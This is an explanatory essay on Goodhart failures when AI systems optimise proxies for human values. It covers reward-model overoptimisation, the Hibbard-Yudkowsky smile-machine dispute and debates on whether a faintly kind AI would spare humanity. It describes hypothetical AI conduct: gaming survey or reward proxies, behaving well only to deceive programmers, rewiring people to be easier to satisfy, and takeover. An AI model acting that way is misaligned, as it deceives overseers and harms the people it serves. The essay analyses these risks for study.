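# Goodhart failures when AI systems represent human values through proxies

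## What a Goodhart failure is when the target is a person's values

An AI system that serves people has to work from something that represents what they want, such as a survey answer, a star rating or a model of a typical user. Suppose a city asks a system to keep its residents satisfied and judges the results by a monthly survey. The system can repair the buses and shorten the queue at the clinic. It can also persuade residents to tick "satisfied" without fixing the buses or, if nobody checks who is answering, submit forms for simulated residents who always say they are satisfied. All of these raise the survey score, but only the improvements to services do much for residents.

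The survey score is a proxy, which is something a system measures or optimises in place of what somebody wants. A Goodhart failure occurs when optimising a proxy stops improving what the proxy was meant to track, or damages it. The simulated residents are stand-ins, which are things that satisfy a proxy for a person's values in that person's place. Builders could plausibly give a system some concern for people but get that concern slightly wrong. Whether the system then looks after people or fills in surveys for simulated ones depends on the kind of concern it has and how hard it optimises.

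### Where the law comes from

The economist Charles Goodhart worked at the Bank of England when it gave up direct controls on lending. The Bank did so partly because he had found a stable statistical relation between the amount of money people hold, their incomes and interest rates. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalled that the relation broke down within a couple of years. In other developed countries too, he wrote, the relation that failed worst was nearly always the one for the central bank's preferred measure of money. In a footnote to a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, he had joked that a statistical regularity collapses whenever a government relies on it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists that paper as the first to refer to Goodhart's law.

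Outside economics, the footnote has become the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't explain why the measure goes bad, and the reasons differ enough to call for different remedies.

### Four ways an approval score goes wrong

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms. In their set-up, a "regulator" has a goal G, which gives every possible state of the world a value, but can act only on a proxy M. The regulator picks a threshold c and allows only the states in which M is at least c, so a higher c means harder optimisation. They define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between M and G because of optimisation. In the city example, M is the survey score and G, for now, is how well the residents' lives are going.

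In regressional Goodhart, the proxy M equals the goal G plus noise X, so selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. The district with the highest satisfaction score this month probably has good services, but it probably also had some luck, such as sunny weather on the day of the survey. If G and X are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount, a district that scores 10 points above average is expected to be only 5 points better off than average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the effects, and unavoidable because every inexact measure has some error. It is also fairly mild, since the top-scoring district is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest of the four problems to correct, by using Bayes' rule to adjust the score downward.

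The mild result depends on the error following a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the same equation produces only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the error is normally distributed. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, the effect becomes strong, and M and G are negatively correlated among the highest values of M. In the city, this would happen if a few survey forms contained enormous errors. Those forms would fill the top of the ranking, and a system that kept climbing the ranking would leave residents worse off.

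Extremal Goodhart concerns proxy scores outside the range in which anyone has checked them. A user who thanks an assistant three times a day is probably getting good help, but one who thanks it three hundred times a day probably needs a different kind of help. A proxy can fail this way because its designers fitted a simple rule to a complicated relation, and the rule is close enough in ordinary cases but badly wrong further out. It can also fail because the relation itself changes past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed its makers designed it for. *Embedded Agency* rates extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the behaviour changes sharply and only as the system scales up.

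In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between proxy and goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example that also applies to approval. Informative answers tend to be long, so people's approval correlates with length, and a chatbot that pads its answers makes them longer without making them more informative. The system can intervene at different points in the causal chain. The city's system might hand out cake with the survey form to improve people's mood, which is a step between how their lives are going and what they write down. Or it might change the answers directly. It could do either without misunderstanding how satisfaction works, and a perfect understanding of surveys would make it better at both.

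Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. If the city pays landlords for contented tenants, some landlords will threaten their tenants into giving good reviews. Manheim and Garrabrant name this sort of case after the cobra story, possibly a legend, in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The other party can also be the AI system. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses "adversarial Goodhart" for a model that actively manipulates its own proxy.

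These categories overlap, as Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* complains that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" does not feel like anything the original law was about. Both complaints seem right up to a point. An adversary works by bringing about one of the other effects, so the label identifies who caused a failure more than how it happened. Plain noise is also very different from the behavior of the British banks of 1972, which changed how they competed for deposits once controls were lifted, though the power-law case is a reason not to dismiss noise altogether. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, sorts the causes differently, along the lines in the title. The four names are still in use, and the causal and extremal categories are the most relevant to stand-ins.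 Filling in forms for simulated residents is a causal failure, since the system produces the score directly. It is probably an extremal one too, because the survey's designers did not have simulated residents in mind.

### What a person approves of, prefers and needs

Describing G as "how well the residents' lives are going" doesn't specify whether G is what the residents approve of now, what they prefer, or what is in their interests. These three can differ.

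A man with a sore foot asks a health assistant about the marathon he has entered in May. He would give five stars to a reply that tells him not to worry. He prefers a hard training plan that gets him to the finish, and would choose it if shown the options, but he would give it only three stars. He does not know that the pain comes from a stress fracture. His interests, meaning what is good for him or what he would want if he were informed, call for several weeks of rest. An assistant that optimises his ratings will reassure him, and one that works out his preferences will give him a plan that has him running on the fracture. One that serves his interests will tell him to get the foot scanned, even though he may give that reply only two stars.

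Approval still has a great advantage over interests, because the man gives it himself, immediately and with almost no effort. Somebody else has to estimate his interests, and a system that overrules people for their own good can be wrong about what is good for them. Its mistakes are also harder to catch, because complaints from the people it overrules no longer count as evidence against it. So developers collect approval and hope that it tracks the rest. For ordinary requests it often does; a recipe with five stars is usually decent. The trouble starts with optimisation, which favours whatever gets five stars most easily.

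### Three kinds of proxy

A system that acts on people's values can optimise an outward sign of those values, a prediction of someone's judgement, or its own concept of people and their wishes. Something other than what people value can satisfy each of these targets, but in a different way.

Outward signs such as smiles, clicks, star ratings and survey responses are easy to record and often easy to fake. A script can generate clicks, and a camera that detects smiles can register a picture of a smiling face. An old thought experiment about a machine trained to produce smiles takes this possibility to its extreme. The fake only has to reproduce the sign, not anything else about the person. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that the online environment and current business practices make such failures worse.

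When builders score a system with a prediction of a person's judgement, they have already replaced the person with a stand-in. A reward model is a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which output a person would prefer. A simulated user is a model that plays the part of a person and reacts as that person might. Both supply simulated approval, which comes from a model of a person, or a prediction made on the person's behalf, rather than from the person. The system doesn't have to fool a sensor or fake votes to get this approval, because the score never depended on the person being present. The failure occurs when the system finds outputs that the model scores highly but the person would not.

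The best-known use of such predictions is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which developers use to turn a language model that merely continues text into an assistant. People see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers train a reward model on many such choices, until it tends to give the chosen output a higher score than the rejected one. Then the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *SEAL*, by Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, gives the same outline. Because no person has to rate the new outputs, the reward model can score more of them than any team of raters could. That is much of RLHF's attraction, and it is also why researchers have measured what happens when the optimisation goes too far.

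The reward model's score may not reflect the runner's interests, either because his star ratings don't track those interests or because the model doesn't predict his ratings accurately. The first problem would matter less if raters' mistakes were random, since random mistakes average out over many ratings. But Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) point out that rater behaviour produces systematic patterns as well as random error, and that raters can be consistent and still inaccurate. A reward model that predicted such ratings more accurately would also reproduce their inaccuracy more closely.

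Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, drew a far stronger conclusion in his "List of Lethalities". He argued that a system that learns faithfully from human feedback also learns the raters' errors, and that perfectly maximising what it has learned would kill the people who gave the ratings. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes this item and asks for an explanation. The first claim follows fairly readily from the errors being systematic, but the second needs further premises about how powerful the system is and how far it can push the world from the cases the raters saw. It therefore depends on a severe form of extremal Goodhart.

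A system may also form its own concept of people getting what they want, and act on that without a survey or reward model in between. There is then no separate measurement to game, but anything that fits the concept still counts as success. If the concept covers anything that has wishes and gets them granted, it covers an imitation person who wishes for very little. It also covers an existing person after the system has changed her wishes to match what is available.

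The severity of these failures depends on fidelity, which is how much of what matters about a person a stand-in preserves. The script that clicks preserves none of it. A simulated user may reproduce how a woman rates films but leave out whether she is lonely. One can imagine a copy so complete that people would disagree about whether it had lost anything. Accuracy on the proxy is poor evidence of fidelity. A reward model that predicted every one of the runner's star ratings would still have no information about his foot.

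### Weight and content

An AI system's aim about people can fall short in its weight, which is how much it counts relative to the system's other aims, or in its content, which is what exactly the system prefers. The two are easy to confuse because "it only cares a little about us" could mean either.

A boy leaves his hamster with a neighbour for two weeks. Suppose she cares about the right thing, this hamster's welfare, but only slightly. Feeding it takes a minute a day, so it will probably be fine, though a little bored. Now suppose instead that she cares enormously that the boy finds a healthy brown hamster in the cage when he comes home. If the hamster dies, she will drive to three pet shops to find one of the same colour. She cares strongly about the wrong thing, and caring more would only make her search harder for a replacement.

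Suppose a system maximises U = wP + (1 − w)Q, where P scores how well people are doing, Q scores everything else the system aims at, and w lies between 0 and 1. Here w is the weight and the function P is the content. If P is accurate, people can do tolerably well even when w is small, as long as helping them lowers Q only slightly. If P counts reports of satisfaction, a larger w leads to more such reports.

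Partial concern is a preference about humans that is weak, incomplete or slightly wrong in content. If a preference covers food and safety, for example, but not company or the freedom to leave, giving it more weight doesn't correct its content. People who hope that a powerful AI would spare humanity out of mild goodwill tend to argue that even a weak preference would be enough, because the AI would have plenty of resources and people need comparatively little. This assumes that the goodwill is towards the people who already exist, rather than towards something similar that takes fewer resources to please.

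## A machine trained to produce smiles

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, published *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column on how people could live safely with machines far more intelligent than themselves. He distrusted Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because laws are ambiguous, and he could imagine a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. He proposed giving the machines emotions instead, above all unconditional love for all humans.

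Under Hibbard's proposal, engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learn into a more intelligent machine, so that human happiness reinforces its behaviour and unhappiness discourages it. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness and act on the predictions. Hibbard saw some of the danger. He warned that a machine maximising a single number, such as average happiness, might learn to let unhappy people die, and he offered a mother's love for each of her children as a better model.

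Yudkowsky (2008) used the plan as an example of technical failure in the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He asked whether the recogniser would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling human face. If it did, a superintelligence (a machine much more capable than any person) wired to it might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

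### How the smile detector fails

*Magical Categories*, a blog post by Yudkowsky, gives the fuller version of the objection. Suppose the training set has three photographs of smiles, labelled positive, and some of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. The machine has to find a rule that fits the labels. Both "a person who is smiling" and "anything with the outline of a smiling face" fit.

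More photographs help less than one might expect, because no practical number of labelled examples can narrow the possible rules for recognising smiles down to one. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Each rule sorts all of these images into smiles and non-smiles, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Which rule the machine learns therefore depends on its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of rule its learning method favours, and it may not be the rule its builders intended. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story he could never trace to a source, in which a neural network learns to spot camouflaged tanks and passes a test on 100 new photographs. It then does no better than chance for the Pentagon, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

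While the machine is weak, the competing rules give the same results, since it can get smiles only by pleasing the people around it. Nobody can make a molecular smiley face yet, so the programmers don't label one as a bad example. Once the machine has its own microscopic factories, it can make them, and the rules give different results. By then, as Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in an email to Hibbard, a vast number of tiny smiles outweighs the programmers' frantic frowns. A reader commenting under *Magical Categories* argued that if the score rises with every smile, the programmers' own smiles add almost nothing to it compared with what the machine could manufacture later, so its main reason to behave well at first would be to deceive them.

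A machine can produce more smiles from the same material by making each one smaller. A 70-kilogram person supplies one smile at a time, but if a shape weighing a microgram also counts, the same mass makes 70 billion of them. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, describes a search over three dimensions: the number of human-shaped objects that look happy, their average size and their average moral worth. Nearly everything people have experienced lies in one small region, where the things that look happy are about two metres tall and matter morally. The highest counts lie outside that region, among very small objects, and the smallest objects that can mimic a smile have little moral worth. Hibbard's goal contains no information about size or worth, so Soares expects it to yield huge numbers of animatronic figures that each take little material.

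A perfect smile detector would not fix the plan either. Yudkowsky argues that even if the detector classified every human facial expression as Hibbard would, a powerful machine could wire a real face into a permanent smile and start copying it. The fault would lie in choosing smiles as the target, since the detector would be identifying them correctly.

### What Hibbard defended and what he gave up

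Hibbard saw a draft of the chapter in June 2006 and objected in an email, *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006). He complained that Yudkowsky had confused his idea with the army's neural networks, assumed a poor implementation of the idea and ignored his later work. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human being, and that a molecular smiley face would not fool it. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) called the scenario contradictory because it needs a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

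Yudkowsky granted that a superintelligence could tell the two apart, but replied that telling things apart is different from classifying them as people would wish. Hibbard's email of 15 June 2006 quotes this reply at length. A florist can tell a silk orchid from a living one and still put both on the shelf marked "flowers". Hibbard accepted "classify in the same way humans do" as the better wording. But he insisted that people agree almost unanimously on what a human is, and that an intelligent machine would learn this consensus if agreement with humans reinforced its classifications.

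Hibbard had already proposed a design along these lines in 2004. One set of learning processes would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the humans recognised so far agreed with it. Another set would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for human happiness. Hibbard said that he now repudiated hard-wired recognition, and that he would intervene if anybody tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 column. Yudkowsky thought the new design only moved the problem, because the machine could mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

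This criticism is fair, since the 2004 design still has to recognise agreement, but Hibbard came to think a different mistake was the serious one. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that his machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and he called the smiley-face argument moot. Soares cites this note as Hibbard's admission of the flaw that leads to animatronic figures, which is not quite what Hibbard admitted. The error he admitted is harder to detect because the altered people are still human and really are satisfied, so even a perfectly accurate recogniser would give them the highest score.

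His replacement design, set out by Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, tries to remove the incentive. Let z₀ be the history of the world up to the moment when the machine starts to act, and z′ a possible future. Write h_d(z′) for what person d lives through in that future. The faulty version scores it as

u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)),

which uses the values that d holds in the future. The corrected version is

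u_d(z₀)(h_d(z′)),

which uses the values d held at the start. Suppose the machine could lock up a keen hillwalker and alter his brain until he loved his cell. The first formula gives this a top score, while the second asks the hillwalker as he is today. The machine then averages over a fixed list of the people alive at the start, so it gains nothing by creating new people who are easier to please. Hibbard also bends the scale so that lifting a low score counts for more than lifting a high one.

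Hibbard says in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a list of his writings, that the paper won a safety prize from the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. The design still has gaps, several of which Hibbard acknowledged. Its list of people leaves out anyone born later, but updating the list, or people's values, brings back some of the risk. He could not prove that the machine would avoid all unintended behaviour. The machine also optimises for the approval of simulated people, because a model of each person explores a simulation of the future and scores it from 0 to 1. The hillwalker himself might hate a future that his model scores highly.

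### What perverse instantiation keeps of a person

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", in which a machine satisfies the goal its programmers gave it in a way that violates what they intended. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, equates it with what he calls corrupting the reward generator. Bostrom starts with the goal "make us smile" and shows what happens as the programmers try to fix it. The outcomes he describes vary considerably in how much of a person survives.

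| Outcome | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces | The shape of a smile | The person |
| Bostrom's paralysed faces, fixed in a beaming smile | A living person with her own thoughts | Her control of her face, and any link between the smile and her mood |
| Bostrom's stimulation of the motor cortex, after programmers forbid interference with the facial muscles | The same person, with her muscles untouched | The same things, by another route |
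| Bostrom's electrodes in the pleasure centres, when the goal is "make us happy" | A living person who feels pleasure | Any connection between the pleasure and what happens in her life |
| Bostrom's digital mind, repeating one minute of bliss | The pleasure, if such a mind feels any | Her body, her future and everybody she knows |

Aiming at happiness rather than smiles keeps something important, since the woman with the electrodes at least feels good. But the goal protects only what it explicitly includes. The last outcome also depends on whether the digital mind counts as one of "us", which the programmers probably never considered.

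Adding prohibitions one at a time does not help much, because each rules out only one method. Soares illustrates this with Hibbard's machine. If it would build animatronic figures, the programmers can require real humans. If it would then drug the humans, they can forbid drugs, but the machine would then stimulate the brain directly. The general reason, which Soares quotes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values, and one of them may be something people care about.

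Bostrom argued that a superintelligence might realise perfectly well that nobody meant this, but its goal would still be to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

### Whether language models remove the problem

Present-day language models can say that a molecular smiley face is not a happy person and can usually explain what is wrong with the electrodes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their training text very probably includes this dispute. But they also sensibly judge many ordinary cases that nobody wrote an essay about, such as whether a widow who says she is "fine" is fine, so a detector that confuses people with drawings is no longer a good example of what machines can learn.

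In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett discussed what Yudkowsky, Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) had expected. In Barnett's view, they had thought it would be very difficult to obtain any function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person does. He argued that developers could now get roughly that by asking GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year. He concluded that this part of the problem had turned out easier than expected and that MIRI should therefore be more optimistic. He did not claim that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 had solved the whole problem.

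Yudkowsky replied in the comments that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into its predictions, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) gives him some support. In it, Hibbard argues that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, generally agrees but answers that capability does not imply motivation. Soares illustrates the gap by pointing out that people understand that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

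But the record supports Barnett too. Yudkowsky wrote that the real problem was communicating the boundaries of a category like "good", which no training data could fully mark out. Soares worried that a machine learning values from examples might spend weeks asking about wind patterns and hills before it asked whether happy-looking figures need brains, which language models do not need to ask. Soares's paper also suggests that a system with a good model of people might already hold the answer, and that the difficulty would be getting the system to use it. So MIRI had named two difficulties, and progress on the first seems a real reason to be less worried than someone who expected both to stay hard.

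How much less depends on how developers use the model's judgement. They can use it to score another system's actions, as Barnett's argument suggests. That is close to Hibbard's 2001 plan, with a far better recogniser. The recogniser would probably rule out smiley faces, but it would also have to judge correctly the strange outcomes that a powerful optimiser finds, which is a much harder test than the widow's case. And the trained system would have to end up pursuing what the recogniser measures, rather than something that merely accompanied high scores during training.

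This second worry is central to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than design them, and that the resulting preferences may not be the ones the developers wanted. Evolution gave humans a taste for energy-rich food, but humans later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies practically no energy. Mechanize, a company Barnett co-founded, replied later that year in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book's case rests on claims nobody can test in advance.

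Hibbard has mostly moved on to other dangers. In the 2012 dialogue he was already more afraid of an AI that accurately knows its wealthy owners' values and serves only those owners, and the 2025 entry on his list of writings is about transparency. Hibbard (2019), a review of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, describes the book's agreement with his 2012 design as a form of vindication.

The open question between Barnett and Yudkowsky is how far language models' good behaviour today is evidence that training has given them roughly the right preferences. Models with those preferences should mostly treat people well. But Yudkowsky's argument about the smile machine implies that a system would behave in much the same way for as long as pleasing people is its best way to get what it was trained to seek. Good behaviour would be stronger evidence if the system knew of an easier way to score well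 and didn't use it.

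## Would an AI that cares slightly about people keep them alive and well?

Training could give a powerful AI many preferences, most of them unrelated to people, along with a faint concern for people. Researchers disagree about whether that concern would be enough to keep people alive and well. Soares's 2023 blog post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* argues that a broad, generous attitude towards other kinds of mind is itself a human value, which an AI would not acquire merely by being intelligent. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, replied in the comments that he accepted the literal claim but objected to what he saw as the underlying assumption, that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all for their atoms.

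Christiano used "kindness" to mean using some resources to satisfy the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist. He had in mind a tiny amount, enough for an AI to make a trivial effort to help a weaker species but not a large sacrifice. He left aside AIs that actively want to harm people and AIs that spare people as part of a bargain with someone else. He thought an AI takeover would probably be a mistake even if it didn't kill billions.

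### Christiano's argument from human kindness

Christiano argued that people care a little about cows, and that they want actual cows to get what they want. If people only liked how cows look, they would prefer well-designed cow-shaped objects. People kill cows for a real benefit, but they would not do it for an arbitrarily small one. He thought humanity would give far more than a millionth of its resources (five cents a year for someone who earns $50,000) to protecting the preferences of weak creatures in general.

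Christiano understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would give people less than a trillionth of its resources. Such an AI would be at least a million times less kind than humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed. Christiano saw no good reason for this confidence. Human preferences are a jumble that varies within and between people, and if an AI's preferences also have many loosely connected parts, there are more chances for one of them to be kind. Hardly anything would select against kindness this small, because it would use almost none of the AI's resources.

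One objection compares the argument to shooting at a barn and then painting a target around the hole. On this view, humans conclude that minds in general are kind because humans happen to be. Christiano agreed that the objection would be fair if people expected an AI to like art, since they would be asking about art only because they like it themselves. But any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to wonder whether the AI will spare it, so the question doesn't depend on a human quirk.

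Other objections treat human kindness as an accident of evolution, such as an instinct for looking after babies and relatives that misfires on strangers. Christiano answered that AI training has accidents of its own. Developers select systems for doing what people like and for appearing kind, and they train them to imitate people, who are often kind. He also doubted that simple confusion explains human kindness, because humans can tell relatives from strangers and the weak from the powerful, yet care a little about all of them. To the objection that nobody knows how to align an AI, he replied that evolution made humans kind without trying to. Kindness may look improbable in advance, since a mind could value countless other things, but he would still trust the one observed case, humans, over a guess about what minds are like.

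Christiano summarised Yudkowsky's longer explanation of human kindness as a list of about ten accidents. For instance, early humans needed to trade favours, could not track exactly who owed what, and used empathy to predict each other. On Christiano's reading, Yudkowsky concluded that aliens might have a 5% chance of being nice and AI systems almost none. How far the list supports this depends on how the accidents combine. Suppose each of ten accidents independently has an even chance of occurring in a given kind of mind. If kindness requires all ten, about one kind of mind in a thousand has it. If any one of them produces a little kindness, about 999 in a thousand have some. Christiano read the list in the second way, as many separate influences mixing together. He added that a long list makes humans look less exceptional, since a sum of many independent influences tends to average out.

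Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were not very clever, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, which gives training time to remove kindness. He thought this would happen only if kindness were a real disadvantage in training, but agreed that an AI trained for long enough on cases where it was would eventually stop being kind.

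He personally estimated that an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. Indifference to humans was not the main factor in this estimate, which also included deaths in the conflict over power, AIs that care a little but fail to coordinate, AIs that would have to give up something significant to spare people, and AIs with something like spite. He wanted people who warn about AI to stop arguing so confidently that a takeover means death, partly because raising the probability from 50% to 100% adds little to the case against allowing one.

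### What sunlight for the Earth would cost

Yudkowsky put a price on sparing the planet in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Suppose a superintelligence builds a shell around the Sun to collect its light. If it leaves a hole so that the Earth still gets daylight, it loses a share of the light equal to the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere at the Earth's distance:

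πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where r is the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, and d is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres.

That is a little under half a billionth of the Sun's output. An AI willing to devote a millionth of the output to people would be providing about 2,200 times the energy needed, and a billionth would be about twice what is needed. A trillionth would be only about a 450th of it, but the AI could still keep everyone alive in a way that uses less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky estimated that 800 gigawatts would power everyone's body, and a trillionth of the Sun's output is several hundred times that. If the AI controls other stars as well, all these amounts are smaller shares of the energy it has.

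Yudkowsky argued that an AI would not leave people their small share of sunlight just because it could easily spare it. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune of 170 billion dollars is about 77 dollars, and Arnault will not send 77 dollars to a stranger just because he can afford it. People also can't count on trading for the sunlight. They would have to offer something worth more to the AI than whatever it could make with the light, and the AI would have to be unable to get that thing more easily elsewhere. Yudkowsky compared this to trying to get the 77 dollars by selling Arnault a biscuit.

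This doesn't refute Christiano, and Yudkowsky didn't claim it did. He was answering people who expect the size of the Solar System to protect humanity from an AI that doesn't care about people at all. He said explicitly that the outcome depends entirely on whether the AI wants to preserve people. If it does, even slightly, then how little it would have to give up to preserve them supports Christiano's argument.

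### What people might get if an AI satisfied their preferences

Soares used the term "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" had too many associations. He granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. His main doubt was about what "satisfying preferences" would mean to the AI.

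Suppose a woman says she wants to give up smoking but buys a packet of cigarettes every morning. If an AI grants her wishes, she might ask never to crave anything again, and then find that she no longer wants to eat or see her friends. Soares expected that only the most careful and conscientious people would use such wishes in ways that left them alive and well. An AI that follows her stated preferences takes her cigarettes away, but it also acts on what she says about her brother during a quarrel. An AI that follows her revealed preferences, the ones her choices show, delivers a packet every morning until smoking kills her.

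Soares hoped an AI would interpret people's preferences as their coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what they would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. Such an AI would probably help the woman to stop, and would ignore the remark about her brother. Soares did not doubt that a superintelligence could work out CEV, but there are so many ways to care about preferences that it seemed unlikely to him that an AI would care in the way that leads to CEV. He also asked what a pseudokind AI would do with a baby. A baby wants milk, warmth and company, and has no view about growing up, so an AI could satisfy all its preferences and never let it age.

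Two years later, Yudkowsky and Soares gave a longer list of readings in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They assume, for the sake of argument, that an AI picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources to it.

| What the AI does | What happens to the people |
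|---|---|
| Grants any wish, within a small budget of matter and energy | They all die the first time somebody wishes for humanity's destruction |
| Keeps people apart so that they can't kill each other, and gives each a limited supply of wishes | All but the most cautious and thoughtful ruin their minds or their lives |
| Builds a small habitable world and satisfies every apparent preference, including spite and vengeance | They live among pain and cruelty, with impulses they might have outgrown |
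| Governs by the values of the 2020s | The rules chafe as people grow wiser over tens of thousands of years |
| Lets people change, but influences how | They become something that suits the AI's own odd preferences |
| Counts nearly all life forms equally as "people" | They get a tiny share, and nematodes, the most numerous animals, get a paradise |
| Copies everyone's brain into a simulation and leaves it alone | The first to master the simulation rule it until the stars die out |

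Yudkowsky and Soares call these examples, not predictions. In most of them the people survive, at least for a while, but their lives go wrong. The nematodes are the clearest stand-ins, since they receive what the preference would otherwise have given to humans. Whether the copied brains are stand-ins depends on how accurate the copies are.

Caring about people can be interpreted in many bad ways, but that doesn't make the good interpretation improbable. Most neighbours understand "please feed the cat while we're away", though it could be misread in countless ways. *If Anyone Builds It* answers that humans understand such requests because they share an enormous body of values without noticing it, so the strange readings never occur to them. An AI might lack those shared values, and its other preferences might distort its preference about people. Humans who want to preserve nature might still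 remove the parasites that eat animals alive, if they could. Similarly, an AI that wants to preserve humanity might want to change some things about people, or might prefer something that fits its concern better than existing people do.

Soares had also used this kind of distortion against Christiano's evidence. He wrote that he might pay five dollars for all the fish to get what they want, but not if the same money could help them develop and learn the meaning of friendship. He guessed that humans who met a young alien species would likewise teach it about friendship instead of fulfilling its desires. If so, humans are kind without being pseudokind, and Christiano's one observed case is not an example of the pseudokindness he was predicting.

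### Asking the people concerned

Christiano thought ordinary helpers would avoid most of these outcomes by asking the creatures they were trying to help, and trying something else if those creatures hated the proposed help. He allowed that some utilitarians, who aim at the greatest total welfare, might without further reflection "help" people in a way the people found as bad as murder, but he considered this unusual. He thought respecting somebody's preferences normally includes respecting their independence, and that avoiding killing everyone doesn't require going as far as extrapolated volition.

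Christiano asked Soares to imagine humans in the AI's position. An alien species that can communicate clearly, and whose preferences are about as consistent as those of humans, learns that humans are on their way. One alien says that humans gain nothing by murder and seem to care a tiny bit about being nice, so they may leave the species alone with a trillionth of the universe. Another says that humans will have strong opinions about how aliens should live and will impose something just as bad. Christiano thought the second alien was too pessimistic about people.

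Soares replied that the aliens might never object. He worried that creatures whose preferences are not very consistent could endorse each change and still end up in a state they would have rejected at the start. For example, a shy man might ask an AI to make him less anxious and be pleased with the result. Now calmer, he no longer sees why he should care what his family thinks, so he asks the AI to make him stop caring. After several more changes, all made with his consent, he sits contentedly alone in a room.

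Hibbard's corrected formula would catch this, because it scores the whole future by the values the man held at the beginning. But an AI that held everyone to their original values forever would come close to governing by the values of the 2020s. Another participant suggested a compromise. Someone who cares about an alien's preferences can also care about how the alien wants those preferences to develop, since that is also a preference. The shy man could tell the AI at the outset which changes he would welcome and which he would reject. This seems sensible, but he would have to foresee the changes that matter.

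Soares remained doubtful that even humans could do this well for aliens. He argued that if people are given power before wisdom, it becomes easy to ruin them by fulfilling their preferences. Many teenagers, for example, hold foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if they could. He thought the disagreement came down to whether doing right by others in an "intuitively reasonable" way is a simple, natural thing for a mind to care about. He found it easier to believe that an AI would grant wishes within a budget.

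The exchange changed his view a little. He had guessed that people would end up dead, though he wasn't sure he would put his confidence above 90%. By the end he was leaning towards the view that a randomly produced unfriendly AI would keep existing people and warp them in some direction it preferred. He thought Christiano's argument plausibly supported this to a threshold of at least 1 in 1,000, but did not know where he would settle. Christiano could count this as a concession on survival, but people whom an AI has warped to suit its preferences are not well in any sense he was defending.

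### Leaving people alone

An AI that is unsure how to help can choose not to. The participant who proposed caring about how preferences develop asked whether the worst case was just leaving the aliens alone, since anyone who feared spoiling their preferences could withhold both power and wisdom.

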